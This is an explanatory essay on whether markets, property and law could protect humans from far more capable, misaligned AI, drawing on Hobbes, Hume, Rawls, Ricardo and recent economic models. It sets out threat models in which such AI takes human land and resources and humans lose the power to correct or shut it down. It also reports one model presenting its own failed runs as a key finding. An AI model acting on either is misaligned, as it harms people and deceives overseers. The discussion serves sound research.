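# Whether peaceful coexistence between humans and far more capable AI depends on the size of the capability gap

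## What the dispute is about

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Several companies are trying to build it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system goals that include what is good for humans. Researchers call the degree to which an AI system's goals include this its alignment. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what is good for humans or leave it out.

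Most proposals for a safe future with superintelligence begin with alignment, but some economists, legal scholars and writers begin with the institutions that let people live together peacefully. People already live among millions of strangers who do not share their values and give them little thought, and mostly they come to no harm, because trade, property rights and courts make it worthwhile to behave decently. If the same institutions worked between humans and AI, a future with misaligned AI might still be tolerable.

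Critics answer that markets, property and law have only ever worked between parties of roughly equal ability or power. So the dispute is about the capability gap, meaning how far AI systems exceed humans in what they can achieve. The question is whether these institutions can protect humans from AI that is far more capable and does not share their values, or whether they work only when neither side is so far ahead that it can ignore how the other could harm or help it.

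### The critics' argument

Take a shopkeeper and a customer who dislike each other. She hands over the bread because she wants his money. He pays for it, when he could grab it and run, because he wants to shop there again next week and because she could call the police. Neither has to care about the other. Need and fear do the work, and the critics build their case on that observation:

1. Trade, property and law restrain a party that does not care about others only while it needs something from them or fears something they can do.
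2. An AI population far enough ahead of humans can make for itself whatever humans used to supply, so it needs nothing from them.
3. An AI population far enough ahead can prevent or absorb any harm that humans could do to it, so it has nothing to fear from them.
4. Therefore trade, property and law do not restrain AI that is far enough ahead and does not care about humans.
5. Humans hold things that such an AI could use, among them land, energy and materials.
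6. Therefore such an AI will take them, and the institutions no longer protect the weaker side.

Need and fear together are often called leverage, which is what humans can withhold from AI systems or the harm they can do to them. The third premise can hold even if AI systems remain vulnerable. Suppose humans could always destroy a fixed amount of what AI systems produce. If that is a tenth of their output today, it will be a hundredth once output has grown tenfold, and at some point the threat will be too small to change what the AI systems do.

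The argument's first four steps establish only that nothing holds the stronger party back. For harm to follow, the stronger party must also have a reason to act, which the fifth step supplies. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) separates these two claims in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. He argues that a relationship of mutual benefit ends once AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, but he grants that humans lose nothing by this if the AI can get what it wants without affecting what they have.

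The paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003, is a standard example in AI safety of an AI that would want what humans have. This imaginary AI bears humans no ill will, and its only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. While it needs people to run the mines and steel mills, it pays wages, honours its contracts and obeys the courts, because this yields more paperclips than a war would. Once its own robots can do this work, it respects people's ownership of land that could hold a factory only if taking the land would result in fewer paperclips.

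The paperclip maximizer gives human welfare no weight, and its goal has no ceiling. These two properties need not go together. An AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips would care just as little about humans, but it would run out of uses for their land almost immediately. Mohseni calls the assumption that AI goals have no ceiling the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit. The premise is based partly on an old point in the field, that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Mohseni allows that the premise could be false, but his claim that highly capable AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned for humans to do well depends on it.

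Words like "wants" and "fears" are shorthand here for what AI systems reliably do. Mohseni uses them this way and makes no claim about the systems' inner states. The critics' argument depends only on how the systems behave.

### Four gaps

"Far more capable" can mean that AI is ahead in reasoning (solving problems, planning, persuading), in production (what it can make without human labor), in force (what it can seize, destroy or defend), or in coordination (how well many systems act as one). People on both sides switch between these meanings, and the critics' premises don't all depend on the same one.

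A lead in reasoning does not by itself end an AI's need for humans or its fear of them. A system that can prove theorems no mathematician can follow still depends on people to mine copper if no robot does it, and is still vulnerable to whoever controls its power supply. A lead in production would end the need. Mohseni names two developments that would bring it about: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that close the supply chain for computing, so that chips and the machines that make them are produced without human labor. Ending the fear would mainly take a lead in force. Better reasoning could produce both leads, since a clever enough system could design the robots and the weapons. However long that took, humans would still have leverage in the meantime.

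Discussions of the capability gap most often leave out coordination. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, argues that people specialise and trade because they have different skills and only a limited ability to pass them on. A surgeon cannot quickly hand over twenty years of training, whereas AI systems can copy themselves and share or merge their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Such systems might have little use for trade even among themselves, and might deal with humans as a single party. Rival AI systems might compete for human partners or restrain one another from stealing, but a single bloc would do neither. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI and one of the best-known defenders of peaceful coexistence, does not think AI systems will be as separate from one another as people are. He compares them to ants, which can be counted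 individually or by the colony.

In late 2026, AI is far ahead of humans in some areas and still behind in others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either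 way. Models do less well on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. That is still not good enough, because a person has to find and repair the rest. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its own pilot experiment so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

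All of these tests measure reasoning and work at a computer, not whether AI systems could keep themselves running without people or defeat people in a fight. Humans are still well ahead on both counts, because people build the chips, run the power stations and command the armies. The dispute is about what happens if that changes.

### Three outcomes

The two sides also mean different things by a good future. The least demanding version is peaceful coexistence, in which humans and AI systems live together without killing or mass seizure of property. A stronger version is that humans end up at least as well off as they were before advanced AI existed. A third is that humans keep political control, meaning they still make the laws and can still correct or shut down an AI system that goes wrong.

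Peace does not guarantee that humans will be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose that human income before AI is 100, and that if humans and a powerful AI population failed to reach a deal, humans would keep only 60 because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy. Humans would then accept an offer of 70, since it is better than no deal. Both sides keep their word and nobody is hurt, but humans are 30 worse off than if AI had never come. Mohseni makes the general point that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it ends up with if bargaining fails, and that this need not match what it had before the two sides met. So evidence that humans and AI would make deals and honour them is evidence for peace, but it does not settle whether humans would be worse off than before.

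Prosperity does not guarantee control either. Oldenziel attributed to Barnett and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson the view that AI will matter economically but will not end human dominance, and that AI systems will respect the existing legal system because they gain from trade with humans. Barnett replied that this was a poor summary of his view. He considers it very unlikely that biological humans will stay dominant by almost any measure. He expects artificial minds, together with humans who have upgraded their own cognition, to take most of the wealth, political influence and social power, and he expects fundamental reforms to the legal system. He thinks humans will become economically obsolete, but peacefully, with time to prepare for a comfortable retirement or to join the AIs by uploading their minds.

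Oldenziel then asked what "trade" could mean in such a world, since people who only consume are not exchanging anything in the usual sense. Barnett answered that people can trade whatever they own, including property and welfare payments, and that retired people already live this way.

Barnett expects humans to have peace and a decent living but to lose control, so showing that they would lose political power does not refute him. But his view relies heavily on property law. A worker whose employer needs her can stop working, while a pensioner depends on other people continuing to honour a claim. In Barnett's future, humans would be in the pensioner's position, and most of the power to honour their claims or not would belong to someone else.

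### The main positions

Some optimists argue that AI will always need humans. Noah Smith, who writes on economics, argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the supply of AI will be limited. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, holds that humans have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. This matters, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, because people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power, in politics as well as at work.

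Others rely on control or law. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. Robin Hanson thinks shared values matter less than a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on what they own. Guive Assadi makes a related case for letting AI systems own property too. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that rights to hold property and make contracts would give AI systems a reason to keep trading with humans. They exclude the most capable systems from this argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans", and so come close to conceding the critics' second premise. Barnett accepts that humans will lose their economic usefulness, but argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

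A third group thinks peaceful coexistence depends on whether AI cares about humans. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, says AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, would build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would defer to people because they would remain uncertain what those preferences are.

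Among the critics, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an AI that is indifferent to humans to use up the resources they live on. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors think humans could be in danger even without such an AI. They argue that states and economies have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes that reason. Mohseni holds that trade and dependence can give humans time but cannot replace alignment. He also qualifies the critics' argument, holding that a wide gap does not itself prevent exchange between humans and AI. He locates the danger in what tends to grow with the gap, above all the AI's ability to do without people.

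## Rough equality as a condition of justice in Hobbes, Hume and later philosophers

The critics' first premise is that trade, property and law restrain an indifferent party only while it needs or fears others. This idea is much older than computing. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both tied justice to a rough equality between the parties, and later philosophers have argued about what that connection means. The explanatory claim is that people set up and keep rules of property and mutual restraint only where the parties are roughly equal in power. The moral claim, which someone can find monstrous while accepting the explanatory one, is that the rules are binding only under that condition, so the strong do no injustice to a much weaker party when they take what it has.

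### Hobbes on why even the strong want peace

Hobbes bases his claim of rough equality on how easily people can kill one another. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks this matters little because the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mental ability, because prudence comes from experience, which he says everyone gains at the same rate. As further evidence, he observes that almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

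Hobbes thinks this equality first leads to conflict. It gives everyone the same hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same field become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to strike first and keep gaining power until no threat is left. Hobbes calls the result war, by which he means a known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. Nobody farms or builds, because others will take the proceeds. There is no property or injustice, since both depend on law, and law depends on a power able to enforce it. But fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life give people a reason to agree on terms of peace. Even the strongest person has this reason, because nobody is strong enough to be safe alone.

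Hobbes's argument requires people to be equal only in that none of them can make themselves safe from the others. They can differ in wealth, skill or intelligence to any degree as long as this remains true. He also counts allies as part of a person's strength, so a weak man with three friends is a match for a strong man with none.

Hobbes's remedy, a common power strong enough to overawe everybody, creates a larger inequality than any it removes. Later in *Leviathan* he concludes that the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws. So he gives ordinary people a reason to accept law among themselves, but no legal protection against the power that enforces it.

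### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that justice, by which he mostly means respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He tests this by changing the conditions of human life one at a time, and argues that in each case the rules stop binding people because they are no longer useful. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would claim things as their own, just as nobody owns the air. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would have no use for promises, and close families already come near to this. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will save them, and nobody calls it theft. A decent man who falls among bandits may take the nearest sword, whoever owns it.

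Hume then imagines a rational species that lives among humans but is so weak in body and mind that it cannot resist them at all. However badly humans provoked these creatures, they could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". Humans would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and the creatures could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and only human kindness would limit what humans took.

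Hume's example is more extreme than people sometimes take it to be. He says that society requires "a degree of equality", but the creatures he imagines have no power to resist. A party a hundred times weaker than its neighbour that could still make the neighbour regret an attack would not be in their position. The example shows at most that justice disappears when one side cannot resist at all, and leaves open how wide a gap in power justice can survive.

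Hume compares the creatures with three real cases, and only animals fit cleanly. The superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America, he writes, "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood in the same position towards them, which suggests that he thought this a mistake. Europeans then dropped even the humanity that he says the strong still owe. In his third case, men acting together have the bodily strength to keep women in something like slavery, and in many nations have done so. But he thinks women can commonly break up the men's alliance through persuasion and charm, and so win a share of society's rights. The European case is evidence against relying on the kindness of the strong. The case of women gives the weaker side more hope, because a stronger side that is overwhelming when united may not stay united.

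Hume then imagines equals who do not need one another. If every human could survive and reproduce alone, he argues, they would have no justice, because restraint would gain them nothing. So for Hume equality is not enough for justice. People must also benefit from dealing with one another, and he thinks justice has spread as these dealings have, from single families to whole societies and then to relations between societies.

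Hume's argument about the powerless creatures considers only whether rules are useful to humans. He calls a rule against robbing the creatures totally useless because humans would suffer no inconvenience from breaking it, but the rule would be extremely useful to the creatures. His argument may be enough to explain what the strong will do, since a party that cares nothing for the weak acts on its own advantage. It doesn't establish what the strong owe the weak, because it assumes that usefulness to the weak doesn't count, which Hume needs to prove.

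### Hart, Rawls and Gauthier

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the idea a more modest form in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He explains why every lasting legal system has rules against violence and theft and some way of making promises binding by pointing to a handful of facts so obvious that he calls them truisms. People are vulnerable to attack and have limited altruism, resources, foresight and willpower. They are also approximately equal, in that nobody can dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. For such people, mutual restraint is irksome but better than unrestrained conflict. Hart stresses that these facts could have been different. If people were as well armoured as some animals, they would lose one obvious reason for a rule against killing.

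Equality also matters to Hart because it makes punishment possible. Police and courts work because people willing to keep the rules can normally overpower those who break them. If some individuals were vastly stronger than the rest, the lawbreakers might win. The weak would then have to submit to a strong man on the best terms they could get, in return for his "protection". Hart thinks relations between states have been somewhat similar. For centuries states were so unequal that nobody could organise sanctions against the strong ones, and international law covered only matters that no state considered vital.

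The political philosopher John Rawls included rough equality in what he called the circumstances of justice, the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. In these conditions, people live side by side with moderately scarce resources. Their powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest, and others can block anyone's plans by uniting. They also want different things, and Rawls assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests.

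Yet Rawls did not let strength decide what justice requires. He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, talents or strength, and he rejected theories that give each side a share based on what it can threaten. In one example he discusses, a pianist and a trumpeter have to divide up their evenings for playing. If they fail to agree, both will play at once, which the pianist would find worse than silence but the trumpeter would not. A bargaining formula therefore gives the trumpeter 26 evenings and the pianist 17. Rawls adds that if the trumpeter were a drummer who didn't care at all whether the other man played, the formula would let him play whenever he liked. He concludes that bargaining theory cannot by itself define fairness.

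David Gauthier took the opposite approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), trying to derive morality from self-interest alone. His bargainers therefore know who they are and what they bring. They have a reason to keep their agreements, because people can often tell who is reliable and will refuse to work with anyone who isn't. Gauthier also bars them from gaining a bargaining advantage from harm they have already done to one another, unless they did it to avoid becoming worse off themselves. But these restraints apply only between people who expect to gain by cooperating.

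Suppose two castaways can each catch two fish a day alone, and six a day together. Each has a reason to treat the other fairly. A third castaway is too ill to fish and adds nothing to the catch. Gauthier's argument gives the other two no reason to feed him, or even to leave him the blanket he brought ashore. They may do so because they care about him, but the contract gives them no reason to. Gauthier's condition also differs from Hobbes's, because the sick man is in danger from having nothing to offer, and that would be true even if the other two were no stronger than he was.

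### Why the moral claim fails

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry accepts Hume's theory as an account of when moral restraints actually work but rejects it as a theory of justice. He thinks it explains how victorious armies have treated the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples, and how humans treat animals. He objects that an arrangement can benefit everyone with bargaining power and still fail when judged impartially, which means giving weight to the interests of everyone affected, whether or not they can offer anything in return.

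Barry's title comes from the idea of asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own species. He finds this a little bizarre, and unnecessary, because once we concede that bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, we have grounds for condemning it, even though bears cannot make or keep a bargain.

Human infants pose the same problem for justice as mutual advantage. Rawls held that those who can give justice are owed it, and he included babies because they will normally develop that ability. But he did not make the ability a requirement for being owed justice, and he thought cruelty to animals was wrong. Barry points out that if Rawls had kept strictly to the circumstances of justice, he could have excluded animals from the scope of justice immediately. Barry also asks why a monkey or a dog cannot have a representative when people choose the principles of justice,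 if a day-old infant can.

Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, traces the exclusion of disabled people and animals to the design of contract theories. A contract for mutual advantage among rough equals covers "fully cooperating" members of society, and so marginalizes people with cognitive impairments. Her alternative starts from the idea that people are social and needy animals whose dignity does not depend on what they produce. She also considers Hume's account of when justice makes sense too narrow, because love and compassion, as well as advantage, hold people together.

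I find no good answer to these objections in the mutual-advantage tradition, if the moral claim is the target.

Anyone who holds that justice applies only between rough equals has to say that robbing a severely disabled person is not unjust when nobody strong objects. This doesn't refute the separate claim that rough equality explains why people follow rules of justice, because a rule that ought to protect someone may still fail to do so. Barry's own historical examples support that explanatory claim.

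The powerless could live well under the gentle treatment Hume promises, but the ancient Romans would still have called their condition slavery. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans regarded a slave as unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because the slave depended on the master's will and had no legal security. Sympathy is also unevenly spread. David Richards, another contract theorist, relied on human sympathy to protect animals, and Barry replies that it goes mainly to pets, and much less to the animals that people classify as food, game or pests. He adds that most of the suffering humans cause animals involves no ill will and is a by-product of the pursuit of profit or of publishable research.

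### The state and the citizen

The modern state is a counterexample to the explanatory claim, if that claim means that law restrains the strong only when each individual on the weaker side is roughly their equal. A state can imprison, tax or kill any citizen, and no single citizen could stop it by force. Yet in many countries people sue their government and win, and the government pays for the land it takes to build a road.

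The usual defence is that a state gets its strength from soldiers, police officers, clerks and taxpayers, none of whom is much stronger than anyone else. Hart argues that no government can coerce anybody unless enough people accept its rules voluntarily. An official who wants to seize a citizen's house needs other people to carry out the order, and they could lose their own houses the same way. On this account a coalition protects the citizen, which is Hobbes's point about joining with others, applied to a whole country.

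Hart also shows how far such protection can fail. To survive, a society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members, but not to all. He cites slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa, where the law left out whole groups whose members were individually as strong as anyone in the dominant group. The subject group can even be larger than the group that rules it, if the rulers have the weapons and discipline and their subjects cannot organise. Hart regards this danger as a drawback of central legislatures and courts, which also bring enormous benefits. Their centralised power can be used to oppress people "with whose support it can dispense", in a way that would not be possible in a simpler society without officials.

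Slavery also complicates the critics' premise about need. Slave owners badly needed their slaves' labour, but this need did not give the slaves legal rights, because the owners could get the labour by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the other side needs. A better version of the explanatory claim is therefore that law protects people from a much stronger power when that power depends on their willing cooperation, or on that of others who will take their side.

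The last clause is there because many states protect infants and severely disabled people, who can neither resist nor withhold anything. Nussbaum's point about love and compassion explains why others want to protect them. But those others are parents, voters and judges, so the legal protection still depends on people who have power.

This version risks becoming empty, since one can always find some coalition behind a group that the law protects. It has to make a testable prediction, for example that a group's legal protection will weaken once a government no longer depends on the group's taxes or military service, even if attitudes towards the group stay the same. Hart's cases cannot test this because in each of them the dominant group both held the means of coercion and had stopped regarding the others as fully human, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

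The debate about AI draws on the explanatory claim. Critics can agree that a powerful AI ought to respect human property and still predict that it would not. But the example of the state shows that a gap in strength alone is not enough to support this prediction. Critics also need the premise that AI systems could do without the willing cooperation of humans, including the soldiers and officials through whom governments now act.

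## Trade and comparative advantage across a large productivity gap

A party that is better at every kind of work can still gain by trading with one that is worse at all of them, because trade frees it to spend its time on whatever is most valuable. This is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Economists use it to answer the critics' claim that AI able to make everything for itself would need nothing from humans. The law seems to imply that trade can continue however large the capability gap becomes.

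### Two countries, hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky gives a clear example of the law of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, though he doesn't think the law will protect anybody from superintelligence. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch.

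On its own, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, or 50 in all. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns (16 hours) and 15 hot dogs (9 hours), while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs (45 hours). They swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each still gets the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania works 45 instead of 50.

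Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns per hot dog, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, and trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, such as the 2 used in the example, leaves both countries better off.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at everything, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, and the trade would still save Sylvania 5 hours. But Freedonia would now need about 94 seconds to make its food alone and 90 seconds with trade. The trade would save it less than four seconds, and a single phone call to Sylvania could take longer than that.

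Ricardo's law proves that some price exists at which both sides do better than they would alone, but not that the weaker side can live on what it gets. If the Sylvanians needed all that food every week to survive but could work only 40 hours, they would go hungry even with trade. The law also does not imply that the stronger side gains more from trade than from conquest. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans reaching America, where the land could have been worth more to them than the labour of the people living there.

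The law of comparative advantage also depends on assumptions that may not hold between humans and AI: neither country can take what it wants by force, neither can copy its workers whenever it needs more, and the two can deal with each other without much explaining, checking or waiting.

### What an hour of human work could earn

Wages depend most on how cheaply AI can be copied. Suppose an AI does in one hour of computing what a person does in ten hours. If that hour of computing could earn $1,000 on another job, an employer gains by freeing it and hiring a person for anything under $100 an hour. Now suppose companies build so many chips that an hour of computing costs $1. Ten hours of human work then saves only $1, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. The most an employer will pay has fallen because computing is cheaper, even though the AI is no better at the job than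 before.

The most a person can earn per hour is the value of an hour of computing divided by the number of human hours it replaces:

| Value of an hour of computing | Human hours it replaces | Most a person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| $1 | 10 | 10 cents |

If the AI gets a hundred times better at the person's job but no better at anything else, the ceiling on the person's pay falls from $100 to $1. If it gets a hundred times better at everything, and the prices of what it makes don't fall, an hour of computing also earns a hundred times as much elsewhere, so the ceiling stays at $100. A wider gap therefore does not by itself lower human pay, though competition among people for the same work could push pay well below the ceiling in either case.

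Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), relies on computing staying valuable. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone but still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith thinks computing power limits AI the way time limits the investor, since every use of AI needs some and human brains need none. In his main example, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value when used for a doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human.

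Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that a richer society would demand more from AI, so using it for any task would always mean giving up something valuable. He is right that this cost never reaches zero, but human pay depends on the least valuable job for which anyone still uses computing. Once there is enough computing for all the engineering people want, more of it goes to work worth less than $2,000. If the next-best use is worth only $700, an AI appointment leaves a net gain of $300, more than the human doctor could offer even by working for nothing.

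Smith also concedes an exception. People don't need computing, but they need energy and land, which data centres also use. If energy could be turned directly into more computing, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith thinks governments would prevent this by taxing AI or limiting the resources it uses. He adds that chip factories are also a bottleneck, because they are hard to build and their cost has tended to double every four years. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said it supported some kind of legal limit on data centres.

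Steve Newman, who writes about technology, replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith had switched from an economic argument to a political one. The claim that governments won't let people starve may be true, but Ricardo's law does not support it. Newman is right, and the distinction matters because the critics doubt that human governments could still impose such limits on much stronger AI.

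### Wages after full automation

Economists who have formally modeled this future disagree about how far wages would fall. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He defines bottleneck work as work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too.

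A worker's contribution then equals the computing she saves. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output settles at

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of computing, H is the computing needed to do all the work that humans do, and A is what one more unit of computing adds to output. A person's wage is A times the computing needed to replace her. A falls as computing becomes plentiful, but it settles above zero, because extra computing can go into every kind of work at once. So the fall to 10 cents in the earlier example is not inevitable. It depends on where A settles, and the model gives no figure for that.

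Even if wages did not fall, humans would receive a share of income approaching zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so all living humans together perform fewer than 10²⁸. The world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, and he cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. Their output would be worth their old wages. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. They must therefore earn at least their old wages outside it. The result covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose.

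The proof fails once production also needs land or minerals, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited. AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and combined income from wages and land rents would still not fall, which is somewhat reassuring as long as humans own the land. In effect, he guarantees that people can always go back to their old life, as Sylvania could always go back to its 50 hours, but they can do so only if nobody takes the land they would live on.

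Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) reach a more pessimistic result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a human can. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first. Automation initially raises wages because it makes the economy more productive while workers are still scarce. Later it lowers them because workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. From then on, an hour of human work earns no more than the capital that could replace it.

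If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages in the simulations collapse shortly before that point, and the economy then grows by 18% a year without wages rising with it. A fixed supply of an input such as land lowers wages further. When such inputs receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and lose their premium over capital after 25, even though there are always some tasks machines cannot do. AI that speeds up research raises wages, because better technology also makes human labour more productive. The paper does not combine fixed inputs and faster research in one model, so it does not show which effect would be larger.

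In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell disputes the wage level that Korinek and Suh arrive at. Korinek and Suh take a formula that fits today's economy and change it step by step until machines can fully replace people. Trammell shows that an equally reasonable way of changing it gives an arbitrarily different wage, and he reports that Korinek agreed there was no special reason for their choice. In Trammell's own analysis, full automation can raise or lower wages. If a robot needs far more capital than the tools one worker uses, much of the new wealth goes into better tools for people, and pay rises. If machines that work alone improve much faster than those tools, investors put their money into the machines, and pay can fall towards zero even without a shortage of land.

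In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett argues that faster invention could keep wages up for many years but not forever. Even 1% growth in productivity each year would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each additional worker, human or artificial, has less land and energy to work with. In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because people died and labour became scarce again. With AI workers, wages could stay below that level, because AI workers can keep multiplying as long as wages cover their running costs, which may be lower than a human's. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

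Trammell thinks land scarcity has little effect for now, because only a small share of today's income goes to natural resources. This is compatible with Barnett's forecast, which is mainly about a far larger future economy. Barnett also doesn't expect people to starve. In *Life after work* (2025), he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that people could live well on investments even if their wages collapsed.

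Wages can also fall without a capability gap. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that only matches the average human lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, without reducing employment. The cause is again copying, because workers cannot earn much extra for scarce abilities when those abilities are easy to reproduce.

### New tasks and a preference for people

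History gives some reason to doubt these forecasts. Smith points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after decades of automation, and that jobs such as digital media marketing did not exist in 1950. If new kinds of work keep appearing, people may always have work to do.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. An AI that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job existed. Their reply holds only if human work is made up of a limited set of operations. In their own model, wages can rise forever if the complexity of work has no limit, enough hard tasks remain and land is not a bottleneck. But the optimist is then relying on AI never getting ahead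 of people at everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies some work where people still have an edge, including checking what AI produces, deciding what it should aim for and coping with situations nobody foresaw, but predicts that this edge will shrink.

People may also want a human to do certain jobs even when a machine would do them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. But people might find it hard to defend human judges once AI judges were plainly fairer, and they might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one. Reserving jobs for humans also means giving up more output over time. In Korinek and Suh's model, when a planner holds back automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible, society eventually gives up almost everything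 it could have produced.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch counts for much when the stakes are high, and asks whether anyone would choose a human doctor for a sick child over a far better AI one. He thinks people may keep jobs in hospitality and live performance, though. Fortune (2026) summed up his reasoning as being that much of this work isn't important enough to automate. That would protect the jobs but not the pay, because employers would automate the work once wages exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it.

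For a preference for human service to keep people employed, customers must also have money. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that humans will own the AI systems and spend the profits on things other humans make. If AI systems came to own most wealth, this demand would depend on the property humans still had. Smith says his argument assumes that humans own AI, and he worries that AI could demand ownership.

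### Ants and the cost of dealing

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks they have the wrong explanation for this. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, guarding crops against other insects or repairing cracks too small for human hands. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner. People can't get most of this work by force, because force would just kill the ants.

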